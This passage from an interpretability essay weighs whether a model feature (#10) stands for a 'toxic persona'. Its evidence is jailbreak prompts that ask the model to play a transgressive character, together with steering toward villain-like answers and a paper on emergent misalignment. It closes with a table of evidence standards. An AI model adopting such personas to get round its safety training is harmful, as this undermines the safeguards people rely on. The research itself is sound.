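The name "toxic persona" adds a claim about content, that #10 stands for a kind of character. The best evidence comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers separated jailbreaks that tell the model to play a transgressive character from those that use other tricks. When one prompt of each kind is picked at random, #10 is more active on the character prompt 93% of the time. When a character prompt is compared with a harmless instruction instead, the figure is 96%. In the steering experiments, the model's answers took on the manner of a comic villain, which shows that the model can also use the information #10 carries.

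These comparisons leave out harmless characters and toxic text that involves no character. #10 might respond to nastiness, and jailbreaks that describe a nasty character at length might contain more of it. A good test would include a villain who speaks politely and a kind person who swears. If #10 responded only to the swearing, "toxic language" would be the better label, and every steering result would still hold.

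*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses a test designed to separate persona from style, which earlier work on activations had found entangled. It also extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists. This guards against choosing features because they differ in a misaligned model and then finding a name that fits. It also makes it easier to argue that the directions were already there for training to use.

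### What each relation needs

The same questions apply to any claim that a feature F underlies a behaviour B. The table lists the minimum evidence an author should have before using the word, and some claims will need more.

| Relation | What it adds | Minimum evidence | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | B can't vary while F stays the same | A simple rule from F to B that also holds on new inputs | Treating a good predictor as a cause |
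| Grounding | B holds because of F, and not the other way round | Evidence for a specific relation, such as causation or parthood | Treating "grounded in" as an account of how F produces B |
| Causation | Changing F changes B | An intervention on F that does more than random changes of the same size | Calling F the only cause, or extending the effect to untested inputs |
| Constitution | F is a working part of what produces B | Recordings and interventions on the same prompts, with F in its normal range | Treating one part as the whole mechanism |
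| Implementation | F plays the role of a variable in an algorithm | Swaps between inputs that match the algorithm's predictions, under a stated and limited class of maps | Writing of "the algorithm" when others fit as well |
| Representation | F stands for something, and can be wrong about it | F carries the information, the model uses it, and correcting F corrects the model's mistakes | Taking a label that fits the activations as an explanation of B |
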